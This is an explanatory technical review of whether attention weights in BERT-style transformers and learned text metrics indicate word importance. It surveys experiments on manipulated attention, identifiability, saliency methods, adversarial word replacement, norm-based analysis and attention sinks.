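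| Task | Accuracy without the marked words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 75.9% | under 0.01% |

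BERT needed the pronouns to reach 99.8 percent accuracy on the first task, yet they received almost no attention from the marker token. Smaller networks did not always stay accurate. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.0 percent under the strong penalty, and a network that did not mix information between words fell to chance.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways the smaller networks succeeded. After training, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 percent of biographies correctly, so the information must have reached it through neighbouring positions. The network without mixing dropped to about 50 percent, so it had been relying on the tiny weights. Its vectors for the pronouns had grown during training, which made up for the low weights.

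The paper doesn't trace how BERT did this. With the path through neighbours blocked, BERT may have combined tiny weights with large vectors. Or the marker token may have taken in information from the pronouns at an early layer, with the penalty applied only later, since the paper doesn't make clear which layers the penalty covered.

They also showed heat maps from a biased BiLSTM to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66 percent of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised attention, though both networks relied on gender. The students rated the misleading heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4.

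These results show that BERT, the design BLEURT uses, can depend on words with low attention weights. They don't show how often an ordinary text metric does, because nobody trains one with such a penalty.

### When different weights must give the same output

The results so far come from experiments, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in the original exchange also relied on experiments. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely, and they prove mathematically that the weights are not identifiable for long enough texts.

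Take one reading position in a text of n tokens. Its attention weights form a row a of n numbers. The head's contribution to the layer's output is aT, where the matrix T has one row per token, containing that token's value after multiplication by the output matrix. Now suppose some other row of numbers, ã, satisfies ãT = 0. Adding it to the weights changes nothing:

(a + ã)T = aT + ãT = aT

When n is at least d + 2, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. Each value has only d numbers, so the rank of T, the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most d. The rows ã for which ãT = 0 therefore form a space of dimension at least n − d. The new weights must add up to 1, so the entries of ã must add up to 0, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least one. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so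 adding a small enough multiple of any remaining nonzero ã keeps them positive.

A head with three tokens and values of length 1 meets this condition. In the earlier invented example, the values were 1, 0.5 and 0, the weights were 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, and the output was 0.854. If we add 0.12 to both the first and third weights and subtract 0.24 from the second, the weights become 0.841, 0.025 and 0.133. The output is still 0.854, but the third token now has ten times its original weight.

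In both sizes of BERT, d is 64, so the proof applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. Many single translated sentences are shorter. BLEURT joins the candidate and the reference into one input, so shorter sentences can reach that length. Inputs to metrics for summaries or whole documents reach it easily.

The proof treats the weights as free numbers, but a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. This limitation resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) takes this computation into account and finds that identifiability also depends heavily on the length of the keys. So the head may be unable to produce some of the infinitely many alternative sets of weights.

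Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that T turns into zero and keeps the part that affects the output. Raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts grow to 128 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, the correction removes raw attention's peak at the token that separates sentences. However, the corrected weights can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

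A second finding in the same paper matters more for short texts. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT still comes from the word at its own position. The median was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed most to the vector at 30 percent of positions. A simple linear transformation still recovered 93 percent of the original words from the last layer, but each vector also carries information from other words, so a late-layer weight on the vector at "sharply" is partly a weight on "fell".

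### Is attention the right thing to measure?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought the dispute had skipped the obvious question of why researchers should use attention at all. The goal in most papers on the subject was to show a model's developers which input words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose.

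Saliency methods are a kind of attribution method. The simplest multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of inputs that lead from a blank text to the real one, because a single gradient can be close to zero even for an important word. Occlusion erases a word's vector and measures how much the output changes. All of these methods cover the entire computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step, after information from different words has started to mix. Attention weights are also only slightly easier to obtain, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

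This argument against measuring importance with attention is hard to answer. Researchers had been validating attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova reasonably ask why they didn't just use the gradients. Their advice also applies to learned metrics, since word-replacement tests can show which words a metric reacts to without looking at attention.

But the low-attention explanation concerns the cause of a small score drop, which that measurement does not identify. Bastings and Filippova explicitly accept studying the role of attention as a legitimate aim. So their argument removes any reason to treat attention weights as a measure of importance, but it does not rule out the hypothesis that low attention causes the small drop.

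They also list weaknesses of saliency methods. Erasing a word can give the model an input unlike those it was trained on, and some of the methods give unreliable results. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods tend to disagree, which weakens the 2019 correlation argument a little. If there is no agreed measure of importance, weak agreement with one measure is weaker evidence against attention. Still, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures that mostly agreed with each other, and attention agreed only weakly with them.

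### Why the dispute went on

In a 2022 survey, Bibal and colleagues blamed part of the confusion on poor communication. Researchers had contributed without citing work from other areas, and sometimes without citing work from their own. They also meant different things by "explanation". Some wanted faithful explanations and others plausible ones. Some wanted to explain a single decision, while others wanted to describe what a network's attention does in general, for example that certain heads in BERT link verbs to their objects. These general patterns don't show why a network made a particular decision, which is what the original dispute was about.

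The effect of changing attention weights also depended on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, in which random attention weights hardly affected text classification while equal weights badly damaged translation. Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5 in English-to-German translation. Metrics that compare a candidate with a reference inside one network may therefore depend on attention more than the film-review classifiers of 2019 did. But a translation network penalised for attending to the matching source words scored 23.7 with only a third of the usual attention on them.

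Most of this evidence predates the widespread use of transformers. Of the 22 works that Bibal and colleagues list with a specific network architecture, only nine include a transformer. The correlations of Jain and Wallace and the tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter all concern recurrent or simpler networks with a single attention layer, so their numbers do not apply to BERT or to a chat model. The cause that Jain and Wallace suspected also applies to transformers, which mix information from different words in every layer. The results from Pruthi and colleagues and from Brunner and colleagues both come from BERT, so they apply directly, at least to metrics built on BERT.

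### Later work

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls the attempts to settle the question inconclusive, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the direct use of attention weights as still under debate. Many researchers now combine the weights with other information. One method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only positive gradients, so that a weight counts only if the output responds to it. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), such combinations generally perform better than attention alone.

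Some applied researchers still side with Wiegreffe and Pinter. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a model's attention over the sentences of a legal case to explain its predictions, and tests the explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention. This is a sensible test of high weights, but it provides no evidence that the sentences with low weights were unimportant.

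Researchers studying current language models have been more sceptical. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues that attention maps are doubtful evidence because mixing across layers makes it unclear whether later vectors correspond to individual words. The 93 percent recovery rate in BERT suggests that this argument goes a little too far. Kadem and Zheng treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

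*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which a model gives different outputs with nearly the same attention weights. It studies instructions that forbid a language model to use a certain word. Among the prompts that caused most of the failures, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that doesn't directly show how a model uses the information. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

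*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* extends the dispute to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. It shifts attention inside the model, verifies that 16 to 24 percent of the total has moved, and then checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This answers an old complaint about relying on correlations. But it may not satisfy those who accept an argument by Grimsley and colleagues, reported by Bastings and Filippova, that nobody can change a network's attention while holding everything else constant, so attention could never count as a cause in the strict sense. That standard seems too strict to be useful here, since it would rule out most experiments on the inside of a network.

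### What a small weight leaves open

The experiments on alternative weights do not refute the low-attention explanation, because they concern the output for one text, while a score drop is the difference between the outputs for two. In the three-token example, the third token can have a weight of 0.013 or 0.133 with no effect on the output. But if its value changes from 0 to −3 and the weights stay the same, the output falls by 0.04 with the smaller weight and by 0.40 with the larger one. Two sets of weights that give the same output for the clean text can therefore produce very different score drops when a word is corrupted. To refute the explanation directly, an experiment would have to find weights that give the wrong word much more attention but leave the score drop as small as before.

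The dispute does rule out the common inference that a metric ignored a word because the word received a small weight. Suppose that BLEURT scores "Prices rose sharply" almost as high as "Prices fell sharply", and that the marker token gives "rose" very little attention in the last layer. By then, the vectors at "Prices" and "sharply" may contain much of the information from "rose", which the marker token can get from them. It may also have taken in "rose" directly at an earlier layer. The small weight could therefore mean that BLEURT missed the word, but it is equally compatible with BLEURT using the word and treating "rose" and "fell" as nearly the same.

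## Does changing a low-attention word change the output less?

Removing a low-attention part of a text usually changes a network's output less than removing the part that receives the most attention. The evidence that the same holds for replacing words is much weaker. When an attacker on BERT could choose any new word, replacing the word with the least attention succeeded nearly as often as replacing the word with the most. The low-attention explanation concerns replaced words, so the removal experiments support it less than they seem to.

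### Setting attention weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items inside trained text classifiers by changing the items' attention weights. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some were hierarchical networks, which compute attention first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences in the text. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in these networks each weight they changed belonged to a whole sentence.

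They set one sentence's weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the scaling, the text's vector would have shrunk in a way that never happened during training. In the earlier single-head formula, zeroing a weight and rescaling the rest moves the output from z to m, just as deleting a token does.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* removed the sentence with the highest attention weight from each text and, separately, another sentence picked at random. The table gives the percentages of texts it reports for hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder.

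| Dataset | Only the top sentence changed the class | Only the random sentence did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in 9 to 14 percent of texts, while removing a random sentence changed it in 2 to 5 percent. Removing the random sentence also seldom changed the predicted probabilities more than removing the top one did, and when it did, the two sentences usually had similar attention weights. This is reasonable evidence that removing a low-attention item tends to have a small effect.

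A high attention weight was less informative. Even when the sentence with the most attention had a weight 0.4 higher than a randomly chosen one, removing either often had nearly the same effect. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

Their second experiment removed items in order of ranked importance until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a gradient ranking, and a ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The gradient measures how sharply the network's confidence responds to a small change in an item's attention weight.

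Sixteen of the networks had an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still often needed fewer removals than a random order, so attention carried some information about importance.

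The most striking cases came from networks with a single attention layer over all the words of a text, which often had hundreds of words. When these networks used a recurrent encoder, their decisions often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. Serrano and Smith concluded that the words with the highest weights were often not the reason for the decision.

Rescaling the remaining weights complicates that conclusion. Suppose two words have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and all the others share the remaining 0.2. Removing those two words makes every other weight five times as large. A late change of class therefore shows that the remaining words could support the decision when they had all the attention, but not that they determined it at their original small weights.

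The number of removals needed to change the class also depended heavily on the encoder. It was far lower when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side. It was lower still in networks with no encoder, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Attention weights were thus most useful where each vector represented only one word. This is discouraging for metrics built on BERT, which mixes words in every layer, but Serrano and Smith tested no transformer and warn that multi-head attention may behave differently.

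They also point out that a changed decision is a crude measure for tasks with many possible outputs. Changes are easier to measure in learned metrics, because the output is a numerical score and even a small drop is visible.

### Replacing the words with the most and least attention

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) replaced words with other real words and tested models including BERT on two tasks. One task was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other was entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they used 100 texts that all the models had classified correctly.

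Their attack took the word with the highest or lowest attention weight and replaced it with random words from the vocabulary until the model gave a wrong answer. For BERT, they averaged the weight over the 12 heads of the first layer. For comparison, another attack replaced each word in turn with a vector of zeros, picked the word whose removal changed the output most, and then searched for a word to replace it. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each attack succeeded. The LSTM is a recurrent network with attention, and the small BERT has three layers and no pretraining.

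| Word that the attack replaced | LSTM, reviews | BERT, reviews | Small BERT, reviews | LSTM, entailment | BERT, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Largest effect when blanked | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |

In the LSTM, the word with the most attention was a far better target. In BERT, the difference was six texts out of 100 for reviews and one out of 100 for entailment, and chance could easily produce those gaps. BERT did have more vulnerable words, since the blanking method succeeded on 52 percent of reviews, but first-layer attention usually did not identify them.

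The single-head formula allows this, since a search of the vocabulary may find a replacement with a large effect even where the old word had a small weight. But the search also makes the result hard to apply to word-replacement tests, which usually try one new word per position. A single random replacement at a random position fooled BERT on only 0.8 percent of reviews and 9.2 percent of entailment pairs. Replacing low-attention words could still have a smaller average effect than replacing high-attention words, even if the worst replacements are about equally harmful. The scoring form of the explanation needs this comparison of averages, which Hsieh and colleagues don't report.

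The choice of layer mattered here too. With an added limit on how far the replacement could shift the sentence's vector, the attack succeeded on fewer than 10 percent of reviews when it replaced the most-attended word in BERT's last layer, and on 17 percent when it used the first layer.

A successful attack also does not always mean the model made a mistake. If the attacker changes "a good restaurant" to "a bad restaurant", the prediction should change. Human raters gave the original label to only about 65 percent of the reviews altered by the blanking attack on BERT. This matters less for a metric, because a replacement that changes the meaning should lower the score. The experiment is best understood as a measure of how sensitive a model can be to one word, whether or not the change in its prediction is correct.

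A wrong word can have a large effect on the output with very little attention of its own, by changing how much attention the other words receive. An attack on the LSTM replaced "my" with "cello" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. "Cello" received a weight of only 0.059, less than half of what "my" had received. But the weight of "enjoyed" fell from 0.528 to 0.309 and that of "visit" rose from 0.090 to 0.267, probably because the recurrent encoder had carried information from "cello" into the neighbouring vectors. The single-head formula leaves out this effect because it holds the other tokens fixed.

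In BERT, an attack on the same sentence replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed". The word's attention weight rose only from 0.126 to 0.133, and the other weights barely changed, yet the prediction again became negative. The change in prediction must have come mostly from the content of the new vector or from something in the later layers.

### Do influential replacements receive much attention?

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity* used three attack programs to alter reviews and news articles until RoBERTa or DeBERTa, a related transformer, misclassified them. Two programs replaced whole words and one edited letters. The experiment kept only successful attacks, so the altered words in each remaining text had a large joint effect on the prediction. If low attention meant low influence, many of these words should have ranked high by attention.

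To get one number per word, the experiment used attention rollout. This method averages each layer's heads into a matrix A and forms

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. It then scales each row to add up to 1 and multiplies the matrices of all the layers. The result estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position, and a word's score is its total over all positions.

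The system masked the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time and measured how far the text's average vector moved. A small recurrent network then used these measurements and the importance scores to predict whether someone had tampered with the text. The accuracies below are averages over the paper's 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

| How the system ranked words | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
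| At random | 77.5% |
| Attention rollout | 79.1% |
| Attention times gradient | 84.6% |
| Gradient | 88.5% |

Gradients outperformed attention in 17 of the 18 combinations, and attention was barely better than a random choice. Some of the advantage may have come from the importance scores, which the detector also received, but *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also checked the rankings directly. On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, gradients ranked more than 80 percent of those words in the top 20. Attention was notably worse than gradients at ranking replaced words but remained competitive when the attack edited letters. This difference fits the earlier finding that misspelled words can receive extra attention.

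The comparison somewhat favors gradients, because the attack programs look for changes the output is sensitive to, and gradients estimate that sensitivity. The programs may also have changed some words that made little difference. Even so, in these transformers a word's total attention was a poor guide to which replacements had caused the model's errors.

### Agreement between rankings in a transformer

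Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out comparison covered recurrent and simpler networks. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with newer attribution methods and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used 500 test texts from each of five datasets and measured agreement between rankings using Kendall's τ. They based the attention ranking on rollout scores at the marker token.

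Three of the attribution methods are enough to show the pattern. One is integrated gradients, described earlier. LIME blanks out random sets of words and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations on the text with those on a blank baseline.

| Dataset | Attention and LIME | Attention and integrated gradients | Attention and DeepLIFT | LIME and integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
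|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 review sentences | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| MNLI entailment | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI entailment | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In DistilBERT, attention agreed weakly with each of the other methods, but those methods agreed no better with one another. In the BiLSTM, the attribution methods often agreed closely. On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT reached a τ of 0.87, while attention's τ with either one was below 0.14. Low agreement therefore set attention apart from the other methods only in the BiLSTM.

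Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with attribution methods. In one of their examples, nearly all the methods rate "technically" as important, but their average τ is only 0.01 because they order the less important words differently. This weakens the correlation argument against attention in transformers, but it is not evidence for attention. They propose checking explanations against human intuition instead, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

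A researcher with a learned metric can change words and measure the score, which avoids the dispute about which attribution method to trust. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* did something similar with BERT classifiers, replacing one token at a time with a symbol for an unknown word. It scored a ranking of tokens higher when replacing the top tokens had larger effects in the expected direction. Across ten evaluations, attention averaged over all layers and heads had a mean rank of 7.7 among ten procedures, where 1 is best. LIME had 7.9 and integrated gradients 6.7. On this test, average attention was about as informative as these two established attribution methods. This is some of the better evidence from a transformer in favour of average attention.

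For each text, the same paper also searched for the best way to derive each token's importance from attention. Each candidate method averaged the layers, multiplied them, or picked one, did the same with the heads, and reduced the resulting matrix to one number per token in one of four ways. BERT has 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 such candidates. On a set of entailment pairs, the best candidate raised the test score from 0.246 to 0.636.

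Most of that gain may come from the selection, since *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* chose each candidate with the same measure it then reported. On a separate standard, words that people had marked as reasons, the score rose only from 0.411 to 0.500. The search through 784 candidates also supports the earlier warning about picking an attention weight after seeing the result.

### Attention weights have no sign

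An attention weight is never negative, but a word can count for or against a prediction. In the single-head formula, removing a word changes the output by −a(v − m). The weight a scales this change, and v − m determines its direction.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. If the model became more confident, the input had lowered its confidence, and they counted this as a violation. The table shows the share of violations for attention alone and for three combinations of attention with the gradient. The last dataset consists of questions about images.

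| Ranking | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |

On Yelp, the input with the most attention opposed the prediction in nearly a third of cases. One review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model predicted a negative rating. Attention weights can only be positive, so they could not show that "horrible garbage" supported the prediction and "good service" opposed it.

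Liu and colleagues emphasise the missing sign as the cause, and adding the sign did help. But multiplying the attention weights by the gradient's size alone helped at least as much. The result is still never negative, so it must have helped by ranking a different input highest. Attention therefore had two weaknesses in this test, because it lacked a sign and was poor at identifying the most important input.

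These experiments used recurrent and convolutional networks for text classification, and used transformers only for answering questions about images. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models, so there is no obvious reason to expect fewer violations in deep metrics.

A word-replacement test therefore needs to treat the size and direction of a score change separately. Suppose replacing one high-attention word lowers the score by 0.10 and replacing another raises it by 0.10. The average drop is zero, although both replacements changed the score substantially. Attention may still predict the size of the change even if it doesn't correlate with the average drop. The second replacement is also a failure that low attention can't explain, since the score did change, but in the wrong direction.

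### Deletion, masking and replacement

The experiments above removed words in different ways, and the choice of method affects the result. The table shows five methods applied to "fell" in "Prices fell sharply".

| Method | What the network receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "Prices sharply" | The sentence loses its verb, and "sharply" moves up one position |
| Use the unknown-word symbol | A gap with no stated content | Positions stay the same, but the sentence has an unnatural gap |
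| Use the mask symbol | A gap that BERT learned to fill | The network may infer a suitable word from the context |
| Set its attention weight to zero | The original sentence | Other vectors may already contain information from "fell" |
| Use another word, such as "rose" | "Prices rose sharply" | The network receives new and wrong information |

Deleting a word changes the relations between the remaining words. In the earlier example, deleting "is" raised the attention between "metric" and "amazing" more than replacing it with the unknown-word symbol did, because deletion made the two words neighbours. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* prefers the unknown-word symbol for this reason. It also advises against the mask symbol, arguing that because BERT is trained to fill in masks, masking a word would make it look less important than it was.

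Liu and colleagues averaged their results over deletion, masking and zeroed attention, none of which puts a wrong word in the text. Averaging guards against relying on one unnatural input, but it can hide disagreement between the methods.

Masking could be especially misleading with a metric that processes the candidate and the reference together, such as BLEURT. Suppose the reference is "Prices dropped steeply" and someone masks "fell" in the candidate. The network can infer the missing word from "dropped", so the score may hardly change. If "fell" is replaced with "rose" instead, the candidate contradicts the reference, and the metric might lower its score considerably.

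Deletion can also overstate how sensitive a metric is to the choice of word. Deleting "fell" from "Prices fell sharply" may lower the score because the result is ungrammatical, even if the metric barely distinguishes "fell" from "rose". A test of the low-attention explanation should therefore try several real substitute words at each position. The average drop in score would show the typical effect, and the largest would show whether the position can matter at all.

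### Dropping low-attention tokens from memory

Cache eviction provides some practical evidence for the low-attention explanation. A model that generates text from left to right stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text, so cache eviction saves memory by deleting the entries for some tokens, often those that have received little attention so far. Language models often keep most of their accuracy afterward, which would be hard to explain if low-attention tokens were usually essential.

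The single-head result for deleting one word also applies to a group of tokens, which shows why eviction can work. If the evicted tokens held 5 percent of the attention, the head's output moves by a twentieth of the distance between their weighted mean value and that of the remaining tokens. Evicting many tokens at once therefore changes the output little, as long as their combined weight is small and their values are not extreme.

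Evicting low-attention tokens can fail when a token becomes important later. Attention depends on the query, so a date near the beginning of a long document may receive almost no attention until the user asks about it at the end. If the model has already discarded that token's key and value, the new query can't attend to it. A low weight for one query is therefore weak evidence about how much the token will matter to another.

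Successful eviction also doesn't show how much a token contributed before the model discarded it. The vectors stored for later tokens may already contain information from it. After processing "Prices fell sharply", a model could discard "fell" and still have some of its meaning in the vector at "sharply". A corrupted word differs from a discarded one because it is present from the start, so it can affect every later vector, and it adds wrong information instead of leaving a gap.

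In sparse attention, each position attends only to a selected set of tokens, and every unselected token has a weight of exactly zero in that layer. If a replaced word is unselected in both the clean and the corrupted text, a and a′ are both zero. The head's output then cannot change as long as the query, the other tokens and the rest of the selection stay the same.

Even this guarantee covers only one layer. The wrong word may still affect the score through another layer, or through its own position in metrics such as BERTScore and COMET. A selection rule that depends on keys may also select the new word even though it did not select the old one.

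## Why can a token's attention weight differ from its influence?

A low attention weight means that one head took only a small share of a token's vector at one position. The token's influence also depends on the length of that vector, on the other heads and layers, and on parts of the network that attention maps do not show. Researchers have proposed ways to account for most of these factors. When a replaced word has a low weight in a metric's last layer, the most important factor is probably the mixing of words in earlier layers, because it can give a word influence even where its last-layer weight is zero.

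### Large weights on short vectors

A head's contribution to the vector at position i is a sum with one term per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and f turns it into a value and multiplies that by the head's part of the output matrix. Each term is the weight aᵢⱼ times the vector f(xⱼ), but an attention map shows only the weight. If f(xⱼ) is short, the token adds little even with a large weight. Norm-based analysis, the proposed correction, measures the length of the whole term, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖.

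In this invented example, the reading position is the marker token at the start of a metric's input.

| Token | Attention weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.70 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.70 |
| prices | 0.20 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.60 |
| rose | 0.10 | (0, −10) | 10 | 1.00 |

The head's output is (1.02, −0.44). "Rose" has the lowest weight but adds the longest vector, and without its term the second number would be 0.56.

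Real differences in length are usually smaller than this. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the smaller BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that, within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. In the head with the widest relative spread, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction matters most for the separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph. The rank correlation between its weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so a large weight usually came with a short vector. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words.

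Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. So if two words have the same low weight, the rarer one probably contributes more.

A translation experiment provides some outside evidence for the norm-based measure. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-English system's attention to work out which German word each English word translates, and compared the results with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with the norm-based measure, compared with 28.4 percent for a conventional alignment program.

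For a word-replacement test, the useful quantity is the length of the difference between the old and new words' weighted vectors, since comparing their individual lengths ignores direction. Suppose f turns "fell" into (0, 10) and "rose" into (0, −10), and each has a weight of 0.10. Both words have a norm-based contribution of 1.00, but replacing one with the other moves the output by 2.00. If "dropped" becomes (0, 9.9) and has the same weight, its contribution is nearly the same as that of "fell", but replacing "fell" with it moves the output by only 0.01. The length of the difference still omits the change in the other tokens' weights, which the single-head derivation showed can be the larger effect.

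### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 at every position, including positions where the head has nothing useful to contribute. The head can leave such a position almost unchanged by putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows this in one head of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the special token at the beginning of the text. In the paper's example, the beginning token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

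*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traces sinks at least partly to softmax's requirement that attention weights add up to 1. Models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a sigmoid, which lacks this requirement, instead of softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax transformers need sinks, with evidence from tasks that depend on a trigger.

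Barbero and colleagues think sinks also protect deep networks from over-mixing. Each attention step blends vectors from different positions, and after many steps they can become nearly the same. A head that attends to a sink skips the blending. This would explain why sinks are stronger in larger models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46 percent of heads in the 8B model give the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model.

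Barbero and colleagues also state that the first token of a typical prompt takes almost 80 percent of all attention in the 405B model. This is a different measure from the share of heads, which implies that the first token takes at least about 63 percent of attention. Reward models built from chat models of this kind probably inherit their attention sinks.

An attention sink makes every other weight look small. If the first of 100 tokens has a weight of 0.80, the other 99 share 0.20 and average about 0.002 each. A word with a weight of 0.04 then has about twenty times that average. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights would show this, but would also exaggerate the importance of a head whose output is close to zero. The norm-based measure avoids that problem because it keeps the actual sizes of the weighted vectors.

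Sinks may also reduce the effect of a wrong word. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning token, which also removed the sink. This is close to the evidence required for the scoring form of the low-attention explanation, since replacing a word had less effect when ordinary words received less attention.

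But removing the beginning token may also have damaged the model. In a separate experiment with small models always trained with this token, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from similar damage.

Several architectures from 2025 reduce sinks:

- **Gated attention.** Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector at the reading position. A gate near zero turns the head off without a sink. Averaged over layers, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in one layer it fell from 83 to 4 percent. The gate also slightly improved performance on most benchmarks.
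- **Differential Transformer.** This design subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, found that 41 percent of its weights on the beginning token were negative.
- **Integral Transformer.** Kobyzev and colleagues' own design averages several sets of match scores before the softmax. This keeps the weights positive and leaves some attention on the sink, which they consider useful. With 1.2 billion parameters, it averaged 48.9 percent on eight benchmarks, against 47.6 for the Differential Transformer and 47.2 for a standard transformer.

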